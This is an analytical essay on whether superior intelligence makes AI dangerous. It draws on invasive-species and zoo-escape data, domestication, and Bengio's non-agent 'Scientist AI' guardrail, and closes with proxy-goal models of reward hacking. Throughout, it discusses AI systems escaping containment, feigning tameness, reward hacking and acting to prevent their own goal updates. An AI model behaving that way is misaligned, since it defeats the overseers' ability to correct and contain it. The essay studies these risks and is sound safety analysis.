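- Intelligence gave humans their power, not some other trait that they happen to have.
- The gap between AI and humans would be of a similar kind, and large enough to matter.
- AI systems would want things that bring them into conflict with people, as farmers want land where gorillas live.
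- AI systems could manage without people, as people can manage without gorillas.
- People could do as little to shape AI systems as gorillas could do to shape humans.

Human dominance is also a single case, so nobody can use it to separate the effect of one trait from the effects of all the others. Biologists do have many cases of a more modest kind.

### Brains and survival in new places

People have often released animals outside their native ranges, on purpose or by accident. If intelligence helps an animal cope with unfamiliar surroundings, more intelligent species should survive these releases more often.

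Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, tested this with historical records of mammal introductions around the world. They counted a release as a success if it led to a persistent population, and left out releases from the previous 20 years because it was too early to judge them. Large animals have large brains whatever their abilities, so the researchers used relative brain size, which is how far a species' brain size is above or below that expected for its body weight and taxonomic order.

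The final analysis covered 66 species. Of 446 attempts to introduce them, 343 succeeded, or 77 per cent. Relative brain size, but not absolute brain size, predicted success. The link remained after the researchers allowed for the number of animals released, the range of habitats each species uses, and the tendency of related species and of releases in the same region to have similar outcomes. Sol and other biologists had already found the same pattern in birds, first in New Zealand and then, in 2005, worldwide.

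Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, also found relatively larger brains among successful amphibian and reptile invaders in all of the world's seven biogeographic regions except Australasia. Brain size is a crude measure of intelligence. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* uses a closer measure, how readily a species comes up with new behaviour. Among 247 bird species living outside their native ranges, the more innovative ones established themselves more often.

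Other studies found no sign that larger brains help a species establish itself in a new place. The ecologist John Drake analysed 133 introductions of 17 fish species and saw no effect of relative brain size, according to Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species*. Fish that guard their eggs or bear live young did better than other fish. For parrots in the United States, *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* reports that only the time since a species' first introduction predicted whether it became an established breeder, though the model was cursory. Birds on oceanic islands have relatively large brains, but they seem to have evolved most of the difference after they arrived. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* notes that the common colonists include small-brained pigeons and rails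 as well as crows and parrots.

Intelligence probably helps many land animals survive in unfamiliar surroundings. That fits Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but survival falls far short of dominance. These studies count a herd of deer that persists in one valley as a success, even if it harms nothing. In mammals, the number of animals released also predicted success, with stronger statistical support than brain size had. Mammals' brains also differ far less from each other than an ant's does from a person's, so the results can't be extrapolated to a gap that large.

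### Extinctions without intelligence

In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that superior intelligence is not the deciding factor in extinctions. Their main example is plants, which have no brains. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species died out, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

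A recent example is chytridiomycosis, an amphibian disease caused by two species of chytrid fungus, one of which has done nearly all the known damage. In *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (2019), Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues linked the disease to declines in at least 501 amphibian species over half a century. They classed 90 of these as confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90 per cent of their numbers. Declines peaked in the 1980s, at least a decade before anyone discovered the fungus.

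The fungus does not plan, and Scheele and colleagues attribute its effects to how deadly it is, how many species it can infect, how fast it spreads, and how well it persists in the environment and in host animals that act as reservoirs. They group it with rodents, which threaten 420 species, and cats, which threaten 430.

Other biologists dispute the count. In *Comment on "Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity"* (2020), Lambert, Womack and colleagues called the data and methods deficient. They could not reproduce the grading of the evidence, and they noted that for 21 species the only reference was a survey of expert opinion. Scheele's team stood by the figure in a *Response to comment* (2020). The dispute is about which species the disease has affected and how many, but the comparison with AI does not depend on the exact number.

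Introduced predators have a similar record. According to *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, invasive species were a listed cause in 261 of 782 animal extinctions, and invasive predators are far more likely than invasive competitors to wipe out a native species. On Guam, the worst predator of birds was the brown tree snake, which is hardly more intelligent than a bird. Australia has lost at least 40 mammal species since 1788. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* strongly implicates domestic cats and red foxes in most of those losses and rejects a 2025 article that found no compelling evidence against them.

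A species does not need to be intelligent to destroy others. If biologists ranked species by how many others they threaten, humans would come first, followed by a fungus, some rodents and the cat. Intelligent animals such as gorillas and dolphins would not be near the top. This ranking does not support the claim that every increase in intelligence makes a species more dangerous. It is compatible with a threshold that only humans have crossed, but a single species is weak evidence that such a threshold exists.

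Defenders of the analogy can point out that people were responsible for most of these cases, since they shipped the rats, cats and foxes, and their trade helped to spread the fungus. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* attributes most bird extinctions since 1500 to humans, directly or indirectly. Only one subspecies is known to have died out through a natural catastrophe, a volcanic eruption. A chytrid fungus is deadly to little besides amphibians. People have endangered birds, whales, forests and frogs by completely different means, and that breadth does look like a product of intelligence.

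But the harm to frogs came from shipping, farming and the pet trade, and hardly anyone was trying to kill them, as the ant comparison would predict. The biological record therefore suggests that a very capable AI system could cause immense damage as a side effect of large projects, and that a rather stupid one could do so if it spread easily and was hard to remove.

### Culture, numbers and cooperation

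Humans differ from gorillas in more than individual brainpower. On a rival account, humans are dominant because they can cooperate in very large groups and because they have culture, the knowledge and techniques that they learn from one another and add to over generations.

The timing supports this view. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for most of that time it was a fairly rare animal. Human brains did not suddenly grow when people took up farming some 12,000 years ago, or when they built steam engines. What grew was the number of people and the stock of things they knew. (Hunters with stone tools probably did help to exterminate mammoths and other large animals long before farming, so culture was already doing a good deal by then.)

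*The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, collects examples of how helpless clever people are without the right culture. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers had learned from them to eat nardoo, a fern, but not how to prepare it properly, and they wasted away while eating plenty of it.

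In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children did much better on tasks that involved learning from others or working out what others intended. This suggests that humans start out with an advantage in learning from each other. It doesn't show how adults would compare, since adults are much better than chimpanzees at physical problems too.

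Using culture takes enough intelligence to absorb it, so a gorilla would gain nothing from a library. Human power depends on both culture and intelligence, and the dispute is over how much comes from each.

If human power over other animals comes mostly from culture and numbers, premise 2 of the analogy is wrong as it stands, but this doesn't make AI safe. A company that has trained one system can run thousands of copies of it and train later versions on what the copies have learned. A language model also starts with much of human culture, because it learns from human writing. The danger would then depend on how many systems there are and how well they work together, as well as on the capability of each one, so a study that measured only a single model's capability would miss part of the danger.

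The same account also favours humans. Gorillas had no records of what humans had done to other apes, and they could not form an army or pass a law. People have all of these advantages, and they will have AI systems of their own. An AI system would have to overcome a civilisation, which is much harder than overcoming one person.

### Conquests by other people

Some writers on AI risk prefer precedents in which both sides were human. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred soldiers and overthrew the Aztec Empire in about two years. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than two hundred men. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and came to have its own army and collect taxes across much of India. These cases are more relevant than the comparison with gorillas in one respect, because the losing side could talk, plan, make alliances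 and fight back.

The Spanish were not more intelligent than the people they conquered, though. They had steel, guns and horses, and European diseases killed huge numbers of their opponents. Cortés also relied on thousands of allies from peoples who resented Aztec rule, and Pizarro arrived as the Incas were finishing a civil war. The conquests are therefore good evidence that a small group can take over a large society, but not that greater intelligence makes this possible. The role of local allies does carry over to AI, because a power-seeking system would not need to defeat all of humanity at once if some people saw an advantage in helping it.

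The East India Company's history also shows that instrumental convergence can occur in a human organisation without a complicated final goal. Its owners wanted profit, which is a very simple aim to state, and armies and the right to collect taxes turned out to be useful for it.

A list of successful conquests doesn't show how often such attempts fail. Norse settlers, for example, reached Newfoundland around the year 1000 with iron weapons but soon left. The precedents for a sudden loss of control also don't all support a permanent one. India became independent in 1947, and many other conquered peoples have regained some or all of their power, though others never did.

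### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Richards and colleagues do not expect a contest between humans and AI. They reject the idea that species form a hierarchy and fight for the top position. Species depend on each other in complicated ways, and natural selection often leads them to cooperate.

According to Richards and colleagues, when one species wipes out another, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsuming it, or by changing its environment. They argue that AI can't do any of these on its own at present. People supply its electricity, chips and buildings, so it is not competing for them. It cannot physically hunt anyone, and people control how much it affects the climate. A superintelligence would understand that it depended on people and would try to preserve them, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. This dependence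 would end only if machines could run the whole economy that sustains them, from mines and shipping to power stations and chip factories. Each major step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene.

The argument also applies to species that don't cooperate. Most unequal species avoid or ignore each other, and people have tried to exterminate very few of the animals around them. If an AI system wanted things that people have no use for, people and the system might have little to fight over.

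Defenders of the gorilla comparison reply that differences in intelligence between species were usually too small to outweigh venom, strength or fast breeding, and that humans are an exception because they are so far ahead. They also doubt that AI will stay dependent on people. Companies make money from automating mines and factories, and governments that hand more decisions to machines may gain an advantage over their rivals. On this view, people will have chances to stop AI from becoming independent, but strong reasons not to take them. Defenders add that a system that still needed human labour could control people without killing them.

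This last reply exposes a gap in the argument from mutualism. Livestock do very well by total mass, outweighing the world's wild mammals more than ten to one, according to a 2018 estimate by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo. People feed them, protect them from predators and treat their diseases, but also decide when they breed and when they die. A similar relationship with AI would save humanity from extinction, but it would still be an existential catastrophe if humanity could never get out of it.

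A stronger party's indifference is not very reliable protection either. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* lists habitat loss, mostly from the expansion of farming, among the main causes of bird extinctions, and farmers seldom clear a forest because they dislike the birds. Similarly, an ant hill's safety from people depends on whether it stands where they want to build. As with the paperclip maximiser, the danger depends on the scope of the stronger party's projects.

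Many partnerships between species took a great many generations to develop, and animals without such a history often do badly when a new species arrives. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* describes island species as the most vulnerable because they have little experience of mammalian predators or herbivores and nowhere to escape to. People likewise have no experience of living with machines more capable than themselves. Unlike island species, they can see the machines being built and can change their own behaviour within a few years.

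### Humans who serve ants

Most animal comparisons are about a stronger party that doesn't care about the weaker one. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer instead supposes that ants have somehow made humans serve them. In seven short fictional memoirs, humans describe serving the ants, and each time the arrangement goes wrong or at least disappoints.

In the first case, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They never study anything else, so they don't know what to do when the ants start dying of a disease. In the second case, humans have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies. They breed anteaters on enormous farms, drop them beside the colonies and spear them, usually in time to protect the ants. This is reward hacking, but the ants could not have foreseen anteater farms, and nobody could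 explain the idea to them afterwards.

The obvious remedies also have drawbacks. Humans who may only give the ants information can tell them where a predator is but cannot explain infection. If they may only take actions that ants would recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but cannot develop a drug against the fungus that is killing it. In the sixth memoir, humans may do anything except alter the ants' way of life, and they fill other planets with laboratories used only to protect ants on Earth. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they could understand physics. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, since an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature.

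Conitzer asks whether good instructions are possible, not whether a superintelligence would follow them. But the stories also bear on how risk relates to goal complexity. "Kill any anteater near the colony" is a good instruction for people with spears and a terrible one for people who can run farms. The ants want the same thing in both cases, but people who can run farms have more options, so it takes more information to state what the ants want in a way that covers all those options. If the same is true of AI, the more capable a system is, the more information it takes to state an *intended* goal properly, and the greater the chance of leaving something out.

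How well the comparison with animals holds depends on the size of the gap in intelligence. Ants can never learn what a farm is, but people can learn new concepts and could ask an AI system to explain its plans. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligence would be only somewhat ahead of people, who could then still contribute to its decisions with enough effort and help. Conitzer finds it hard to be confident of this, because a century of work has not made quantum physics intuitive to anyone.

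Conitzer finds it more realistic, at least in the near term, that a system might be far better than people at a few things and worse at others. Such a system might release an organism that kills everyone but be unable to keep itself running for a year afterwards. It would be an existential risk, but its relation to humans would be more like that of the chytrid fungus to amphibians than that of humans to ants.

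### Domestication as a closer comparison

People build AI systems, but gorillas did not build humans. Conitzer acknowledges this difference but sets it aside because it does not change what successful alignment would look like. However, it does affect how likely alignment is to succeed.

Animals compete for food and territory because natural selection favoured those that did. Developers select AI systems, much as breeders select animals, but for traits such as usefulness to customers, so the systems need not have the same drive to compete. The case for existential risk therefore relies on instrumental convergence rather than on inherited rivalry.

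Breeding can change an animal's behaviour quickly. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment with foxes from fur farms, allowing only the tamest to reproduce. Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the experiment, reported in 1999 that by the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups belonged to the tamest class, which actively sought human contact. After about forty years, the figure was 70 to 80 per cent. The breeders knew almost nothing about which genes were responsible. AI developers can likewise train a network to behave better without understanding how it works inside.

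The comparison with domestic animals is encouraging about propensity but much less so about capability. Sol and colleagues recorded whether each brain in their data came from a wild or a domestic animal, because domestic animals tend to have smaller brains than their wild ancestors. Fox breeders were not trying to breed more intelligent foxes, but AI companies are trying to make their systems both more obedient and more capable. There is no example of a species domesticating a more intelligent one. A fox also doesn't know what the experimenters want to see, whereas a capable AI system may work it out and only appear tame.

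The domestic cat shows another limitation. Cats have lived with people for thousands of years and are usually harmless to them, yet they are among the most destructive invasive species in the places where people have released them. Selection for getting along with humans did not stop cats from killing native birds. Similarly, a developer who trains an AI system to treat its users well has tested it on only one relationship, in a limited range of settings, and can't assume that it will behave well in others.

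Hinton suggested in 2025 that a mother and her baby are the only good example of a more intelligent being under the control of a less intelligent one. The baby can't outwit or overpower its mother, but it gets its way because she cares about it. If that is a fair description, a large gap in intelligence does not by itself determine which one controls the other. But evolution produced maternal care over millions of years, by favouring mothers whose young survived, with many failures along the way. Developers would have to produce something equally dependable in far less time, and they would have to avoid any failure in a system already powerful enough to resist correction.

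## The comparison with animals in enclosures

Zoos choose barriers to suit the animals behind them, because an orangutan would climb over a knee-high wall that can hold a tortoise for life. Guidance from New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries describes mesh fences as suitable for species that don't climb. Unclimbable barriers usually have a smooth surface, such as glass or vertical concrete, and keepers have to watch the plants nearby because an overhanging branch can give an animal a way over.

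For an AI system, the enclosure is the set of limits on its reach, such as which tools it may use and which actions need a person's approval. Whoever sets the limits has to foresee what the system could do with everything they leave open. Inspectors of Spanish zoos used a checklist to assess whether animals could knock a barrier down, climb it, dig under it, squeeze through it or leave by a pipe, and whether a falling tree could break it. People understand tortoises well enough to complete such a list, but the worry about superintelligence is that they may be unable to complete one for a system that can think of things they can't.

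The comparison supports two separate claims. More intelligent animals are harder to contain, which links risk to capability, and animals with more complex wants have more reason to leave, which links risk to goals. The claims are separate because a very intelligent animal may never try to escape if it has everything it wants, while a discontented one may try without being able to.

### Puzzle boxes in North American zoos

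Biologists tested something close to the first claim in an experiment published in 2016. They gave steel-mesh boxes with food inside to 140 carnivores from 39 species in several North American zoos. Larger animals got larger boxes, so that a bear and a mongoose faced the same problem. Forty-nine animals, or 35 per cent, got the food out. The table shows six of the nine families. A relative brain size of zero means that the brain is as large as expected for the animal's weight.

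| Family | Average relative brain size | Animals tested | Animals that opened the box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bears | 0.196 | 13 | 9 (69%) |
| Dogs and relatives | 0.193 | 25 | 6 (24%) |
| Raccoons and relatives | 0.077 | 13 | 7 (54%) |
| Weasels and relatives | −0.005 | 17 | 8 (47%) |
| Cats | −0.093 | 52 | 15 (29%) |
| Mongooses | −0.417 | 5 | 0 (0%) |

Relative brain size predicted success in an analysis that also accounted for dexterity, group size, time spent trying and how closely the species were related. None of those other traits had a clear effect. Successful animals got faster with practice, which suggests that they were learning how the box worked rather than just hitting it until it opened.

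The relationship between brain size and success is loose, though. Bears and dogs have almost the same relative brain size, but bears were nearly three times as likely to succeed. When the biologists counted only each animal's first three attempts, the effect of brain size fell just short of statistical significance. Persistence may also explain some of what looks like intelligence. *In what sense are dogs special?* (2018) describes a similar doubt about meerkats, which may solve such problems more through persistence than thought.

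*Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* (2024) found that, among songbirds and their relatives, species with larger brains solved more problems in captivity. But *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* (2025), which cites the carnivore experiment among its evidence, still calls the idea that brain size predicts cognitive ability "highly controversial".

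These results give modest support to the claim that risk rises with capability, other things equal. Every animal faced the same kind of box, and the ones with relatively larger brains opened it more often. But zoos build stronger enclosures for animals that are better at getting out, so if they judged every animal's abilities perfectly, apes would escape no more often than tortoises.

### What escape records show

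Records of animals escaping from zoos are poor. Scalera, Genovesi and colleagues, in *European Code of Conduct on Zoological Gardens and Aquaria* (2016), found that Europe lacked comprehensive studies of zoos as a source of invasive species, and that most accounts of escapes were anecdotes or described single events. In Britain, Defra, the environment department, has published a plan to look into collecting zoos' escape records centrally.

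One of the broadest counts of zoo escapes, by *The Washington Post*, found 134 cases in which animals left the grounds, according to BBC Science Focus' *The greatest zoo escapes in history*. Primates accounted for 17 of them, cats for 16, cattle and their relatives for 15, and birds for 14. Cattle and their relatives are only two cases behind primates, and intelligence is unlikely to explain their number. The count also isn't adjusted for how many of each kind zoos keep, so it doesn't measure which animals are most likely to escape. BBC Science Focus describes it as a survey of news reports covering 130 years, while FlowingData (2025) dates the newspaper's data from 1990 and traces them to a catalogue kept by the campaign group Born Free USA. In either case, the count may overrepresent primates, because an escaped chimpanzee is more likely to make the news than an escaped finch.

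In Australian zoos' own records from 1870 to 2010, however, birds made up almost half of all vertebrate escapes and were the hardest to get back. The National Zoo in Washington released a list of its escapes after a freedom-of-information request, and VICE's *Here's All the Animals That Escaped From the National Zoo* found that it consisted overwhelmingly of birds that had slipped through bars. Birds can escape without being clever because they can fly and fit through small gaps, just as a fungus can wipe out frogs without any intelligence.

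Many escapes begin with a human mistake, but nobody seems to have worked out what share. When 43 macaques left a research compound in South Carolina in 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that a new employee had failed to shut their enclosure properly. It was the facility's fourth primate escape in ten years. At the Los Angeles Zoo, a dozen animals, eleven of them primates, got out of their cages within a year, and the Los Angeles Times' *Animal Escapes Add to L.A. Zoo Woes* (1997) reported that keepers' errors caused several of the escapes. A red panda at the National Zoo followed its keeper through a door.

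Security lapses are common even where no animal has yet escaped. The inspectors in Spain judged 221 of 1,568 enclosures insecure, and three-quarters of the zoos they visited had at least one such enclosure. British guidance requires zoos to hold at least four escape drills a year, yet *Up to Standard?* (2026) reports that zoos failed the question about drills in 36.1 per cent of the inspection reports analysed from 2014 to 2019.

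Escapes caused by human error also depend on the animal's ability. Suppose that keepers leave each door unlocked on one day in 500. An ape that tries the handle every day will get out about once every 500 days, while a tortoise, which never tries it, will never get out. The zoo would correctly record each of the ape's escapes as a keeper's error, even though the same error has no effect on the tortoise. The chance of an escape is the chance of a gap multiplied by the chance that the occupant finds and uses it, and intelligence raises the second of these.

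The best-known story about a clever escape is about Fu Manchu, an orangutan who repeatedly let himself out in 1968 with a piece of wire he hid in his mouth. Alexander retells it in *More From the Annals of Animal Intelligence*, drawing on an article by the science writer Eugene Linden. The story shows that one ape could open a lock and conceal how he did it. It is very weak evidence of how often apes do such things, because people remember and repeat the cases that surprised them.

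Despite these lapses, zoos hold intelligent animals quite well. In 2017, a spokesman for the Association of Zoos and Aquariums told The Christian Science Monitor (*Ollie the bobcat is safely returned*) that its 213 member institutions together were having about five escapes a year, or roughly one per institution every 43 years. The association must have been using a narrower definition of escape than the National Zoo, whose list includes a lizard that ran down a corridor and was back within five minutes.

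This success is weak evidence about containing a superintelligence, because zookeepers are more intelligent than the animals they keep. Keepers have also had many chances to learn from escapes. When a bobcat gets out, they can catch it, then find and repair the gap. People would not have the same opportunity with an AI system if its first serious escape were irreversible.

### What the occupants want

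Zoo records are even less informative about the second claim, since they seldom include the animal's motive. Some of the animals on the National Zoo's list don't seem to have wanted to live anywhere else. Keepers got the red panda back with grapes, and they caught Ollie, a bobcat missing for more than a day, in a trap beside one of the zoo's bird exhibits.

In principle, the claim makes the number of criteria in a goal matter, which most arguments about AI risk do not. Suppose an enclosure has a 95 per cent chance of satisfying any one want, independently of the rest. An occupant with two wants then has about a 10 per cent chance of lacking something, while one with twenty has about a 64 per cent chance. But additional wants can be reasons to stay, as when an animal values the company of its group. A single unlimited want, like the paperclip maximiser's, is also worse than any number of modest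 ones.

AI developers have some influence over their systems' goals, unlike the keepers of a captured leopard. If they succeeded in giving a system a goal that it could fully achieve with the resources it already had, it would have little reason to seek more. But if the instrumental convergence argument is right, few goals are like this.

### Very capable systems with little reach

How dangerous an AI system is depends on more than its skill. A chess program can beat every human alive but poses practically no existential risk, because it can only choose moves and represents only a board and pieces. A self-driving car is less skilled but more dangerous, because it moves a heavy machine among people and can kill them. A fault shared by a whole fleet could kill many people in a day, but steering and braking offer no obvious way to end humanity or take permanent control of it.

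These examples refute the claim that every increase in capability raises existential risk, at least if "capability" includes skill at a single task. They are weaker evidence about general systems. The chess program is harmless mainly because it can only play chess, much as a shark on a lawn is harmless to people who stay away from its teeth because it can't chase them. An internet connection would not give the program goals beyond the board or the ability to pursue them. A general-purpose model that answers questions about parking permits may look equally narrow to its users, but only its instructions and permissions limit it to that task. If someone removed those, it could do many other things.

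The analogy with enclosures therefore applies much better to the parking assistant than to the chess program. A barrier around a general system has to match the system's abilities, and the people who build it have to keep revising it as those abilities grow. A system that lacks the abilities in the first place does not depend on its builders' foresight to the same degree. (Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can decide for every possible program whether it is harmless, but this does not prevent people from proving that a particular program is harmless or from using only programs that they can check.)

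### Removing goals or reach by design

Several proposals try to keep the benefits of intelligence while leaving out what makes it dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe three ways to restrict an agent. Developers can confine its knowledge to one field, which limits its capability; reduce the range of actions it can take, which limits its reach; or allow it to plan only a short time ahead, which limits the number of steps in its plans.

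The main proposal is to build a "Scientist AI" that isn't an agent. One part would generate theories to explain the data it receives, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would not be trained to bring anything about. If asked whether a drug will cure a disease, it would only estimate the chance. Human scientists could use its estimates to choose the next experiment.

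A predictor can still influence the world. If people trusted its forecast of an election, the forecast could change how they voted. A system rewarded for accuracy might therefore come to favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues want to prevent this by keeping the training objective independent of the system's effects on the world. They also suggest asking questions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence.

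They expect such a system to become safer with more computing power. Its training would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computation would bring it closer to that. If they are right, risk does not have to rise with intelligence even in a very general system, and the danger comes from the pursuit of goals. However, their paper is a research plan, and a mathematical guarantee about the best solution doesn't ensure that a real network with limited computing power will come close enough to it.

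A user can also easily turn a good predictor into part of an agent. The user could ask which of several actions would be most likely to make a company richer, take that action, and then ask again. The predictor would still have no goals, but together they would pursue the user's goal very effectively. Misuse therefore remains a problem, and a system built from a safe component can still be unsafe.

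Bengio and colleagues would use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that people build anyway. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the risk was too high. The protection this gives depends partly on how many actions the agent takes. Suppose the guardrail is perfectly accurate and allows any action whose chance of causing a serious harm is below one in a million. An agent that takes ten million actions a year, all just under that limit, will cause about ten serious harms in that time. Someone also has to specify what counts as harm, and Bengio and colleagues think the difference between right and wrong can't be stated formally without listing every case.

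After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced a shared agenda for AI safety research. They considered a similar division, between autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system could be extremely intelligent but have very little generality, like a chess program, or very little autonomy, as a Scientist AI would. The contributors also drew up ten principles for organisations that use AI agents. The first is "least privilege", which means that an agent should have only the permissions its task requires. Another is that people should be able to interrupt the agent.

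### The pressure to widen reach

The obvious reply is that a system with little reach is less useful. MIRI made this point about a superintelligence buried underground, and it applies to less extreme cases. A firm that has to approve every action of its delivery agent saves less money than one that lets the agent act alone. Bengio and colleagues, who observe that the leading companies are concentrating on general agents, expect competition to make some developers less cautious.

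Events up to 2026 fit that expectation. Companies released many more agents in 2025 than before and gave them more autonomy, and by mid-2026 revenue from the most advanced models had grown by more than 400 per cent in a year. But customers don't always want more reach. The Singapore agenda lists doubts about reliability and security among the main obstacles to adopting agents, so a developer who can show that an agent stays within its limits has a selling point. Narrow systems also remain good enough for many valuable jobs, such as driving a car.

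Zoos face a mild version of the same trade-off. Visitors like to walk among the birds, so zoos build aviaries that people can enter. TNT Magazine reported that Melbourne's zoos had recorded 78 escapes, which were more common in enclosures open to the public.

A commercial incentive to limit reach protects people well only when the firm that grants a permission also bears most of the risk. Suppose that letting an agent sign contracts saves a courier firm $10,000 a year, while the agent's mistakes cost the firm an expected $2,000 and everybody else an expected $50,000. The firm will grant the permission, although the world as a whole loses $42,000. A law that made the firm pay for all the damage would change its decision. But no firm could pay for an existential catastrophe, so liability alone would give firms too little reason to avoid one.

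## Mathematical models of optimising a slightly wrong goal

The more freedom people give an AI system, the more their safety depends on its goal. Designers will probably leave out something that people value, and the harm depends on what they omit. A courier firm will lose much less if it leaves the condition of wrapping paper out of its robots' goal than if it leaves out the safety of pedestrians.

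Several researchers have built mathematical models to study when a small mistake in a goal causes a large loss, and whether the loss grows as an agent gets better at pursuing that goal. Their models are attempts to formalise Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people turn it into a target.

### Leaving out something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who can change the world only through a robot. The person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The robot's proxy goal includes only some of these attributes. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its proxy score until the score reaches its maximum or, if there is no maximum, indefinitely.

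In an invented example, a town has ten hectares to divide between allotments and woodland. Its residents value $a$ hectares of allotments and $b$ hectares of woodland at $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so the first hectare of either is worth more to them than the tenth. The town starts with three hectares of each and four unused. The residents tell a robot to maximise the area of allotments.

| Stage | Allotments (the proxy score) | Woodland | True value |
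| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3.46 |
| The robot has converted all the unused land | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| The robot has cleared two hectares of woodland | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| The robot has cleared all the woodland | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The robot does a lot of good at first. The harm begins when the unused land runs out, but the town is still better off than at the start until less than about a tenth of a hectare of woodland remains. A robot that broke down after making seven hectares of allotments would serve the residents better than one that finished the job. (The best division, five hectares of each, is worth 4.47.)

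Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the robot could convert a little more of it into an attribute the proxy includes. This may not be a disaster, since the town in the example ends only 0.30 below its starting point.

Their main theorem gives the conditions for an arbitrarily large loss. Let $s$ be a state of the world, $U(s)$ its true value to the person, and $C(s) \le 0$ the requirement that resources are sufficient for it. The first condition is that for every level of value $u$, the set

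$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact, which here means roughly that anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one missing attribute can fall low enough. If both hold, then for any level of value, however low, the robot eventually pushes the world down to it. The first condition is also necessary for a guarantee of this kind. Without it, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot could maximise while true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

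The town fails the second condition, because woodland cannot fall below zero and losing all of it would do the residents only limited harm. If they instead valued each area at its natural logarithm, the start would be worth 2.20. The final state would be worth −2.30 if the robot had to leave a hundredth of a hectare of woodland, and −6.91 if it had to leave only a ten-thousandth. The loss grows without limit as the remaining area approaches zero. This model suits breathable air better than woodland, since no amount of anything else makes up for having no air.

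The first condition fails for a person who has two bank accounts and cares only about the total. A robot told to maximise the balance of one account would empty the other, and might overdraw it, but the person would lose nothing. Leaving something out of a goal is harmless if what remains is a perfect substitute for it.

The theorem applies whether the proxy omits one attribute out of two or one out of a thousand. Adding criteria to a goal therefore doesn't remove the danger until the list covers everything that can fall disastrously low. This favours the view that risk depends more on the complexity of what people want than on the complexity of the goal they give the system. The theorem describes where a robot ends up if it keeps improving its score for long enough. It doesn't establish how soon the harm occurs, and it has no variable for intelligence. A more capable robot would presumably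 get there sooner, and a weak one might never get past the helpful stage.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves, under five assumptions, that an optimised agent puts too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluators don't cover. It then argues that coverage falls towards zero as an agent gets more tools, because tools can interact. An agent with 10 tools has 45 pairs that might cause trouble together, while one with 100 has 4,950. If evaluators can run ten tests per tool and each test covers one pair, they can check every pair in the first case but only about a fifth in the second. But many pairs may never interact in a way that matters, and evaluators can test the riskiest ones first.

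### Protecting what the goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to make the robot keep every attribute missing from the proxy at its present level. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, and the town's robot would stop at seven hectares of allotments with the woodland intact. But the robot would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down.

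The second remedy is to update the proxy regularly. If the robot can waste resources, this guarantees nothing, because it could destroy a vast amount of something valuable for a tiny gain before anyone reacts. The only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can name the attributes that matter most at the moment, let the robot work for a while, and name different ones when the balance changes. With both remedies, the process then converges on the best possible state, which in the town is five hectares of each.

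Regular updates work only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to respond and doesn't interfere with their ability to change its goal. Both conditions become harder to meet as capability rises. A system that thinks ten thousand times as fast as humans, as in MIRI's picture of a superintelligence, could do a great deal between two updates. If the argument from instrumental convergence is right, the system would also have a reason to prevent the next update.

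### Errors that a wider search finds

A proxy can also include everything that matters but measure some of it badly. Suppose an agent chooses between business plans whose true worth ranges evenly from 0 to 10. Its scoring formula is usually accurate to within one point, but it gives one plan in a thousand a score of 100, whatever the plan is worth. An agent that compares ten plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding an overrated one, and otherwise usually picks a plan worth about 9. An agent that compares ten thousand will almost certainly find several overrated plans, all with the same score, and choose one of them. If overrated plans are otherwise ordinary, its choice is worth 5 on average, the same as a random pick. If they tend to be fraudulent, its choice could be far worse.

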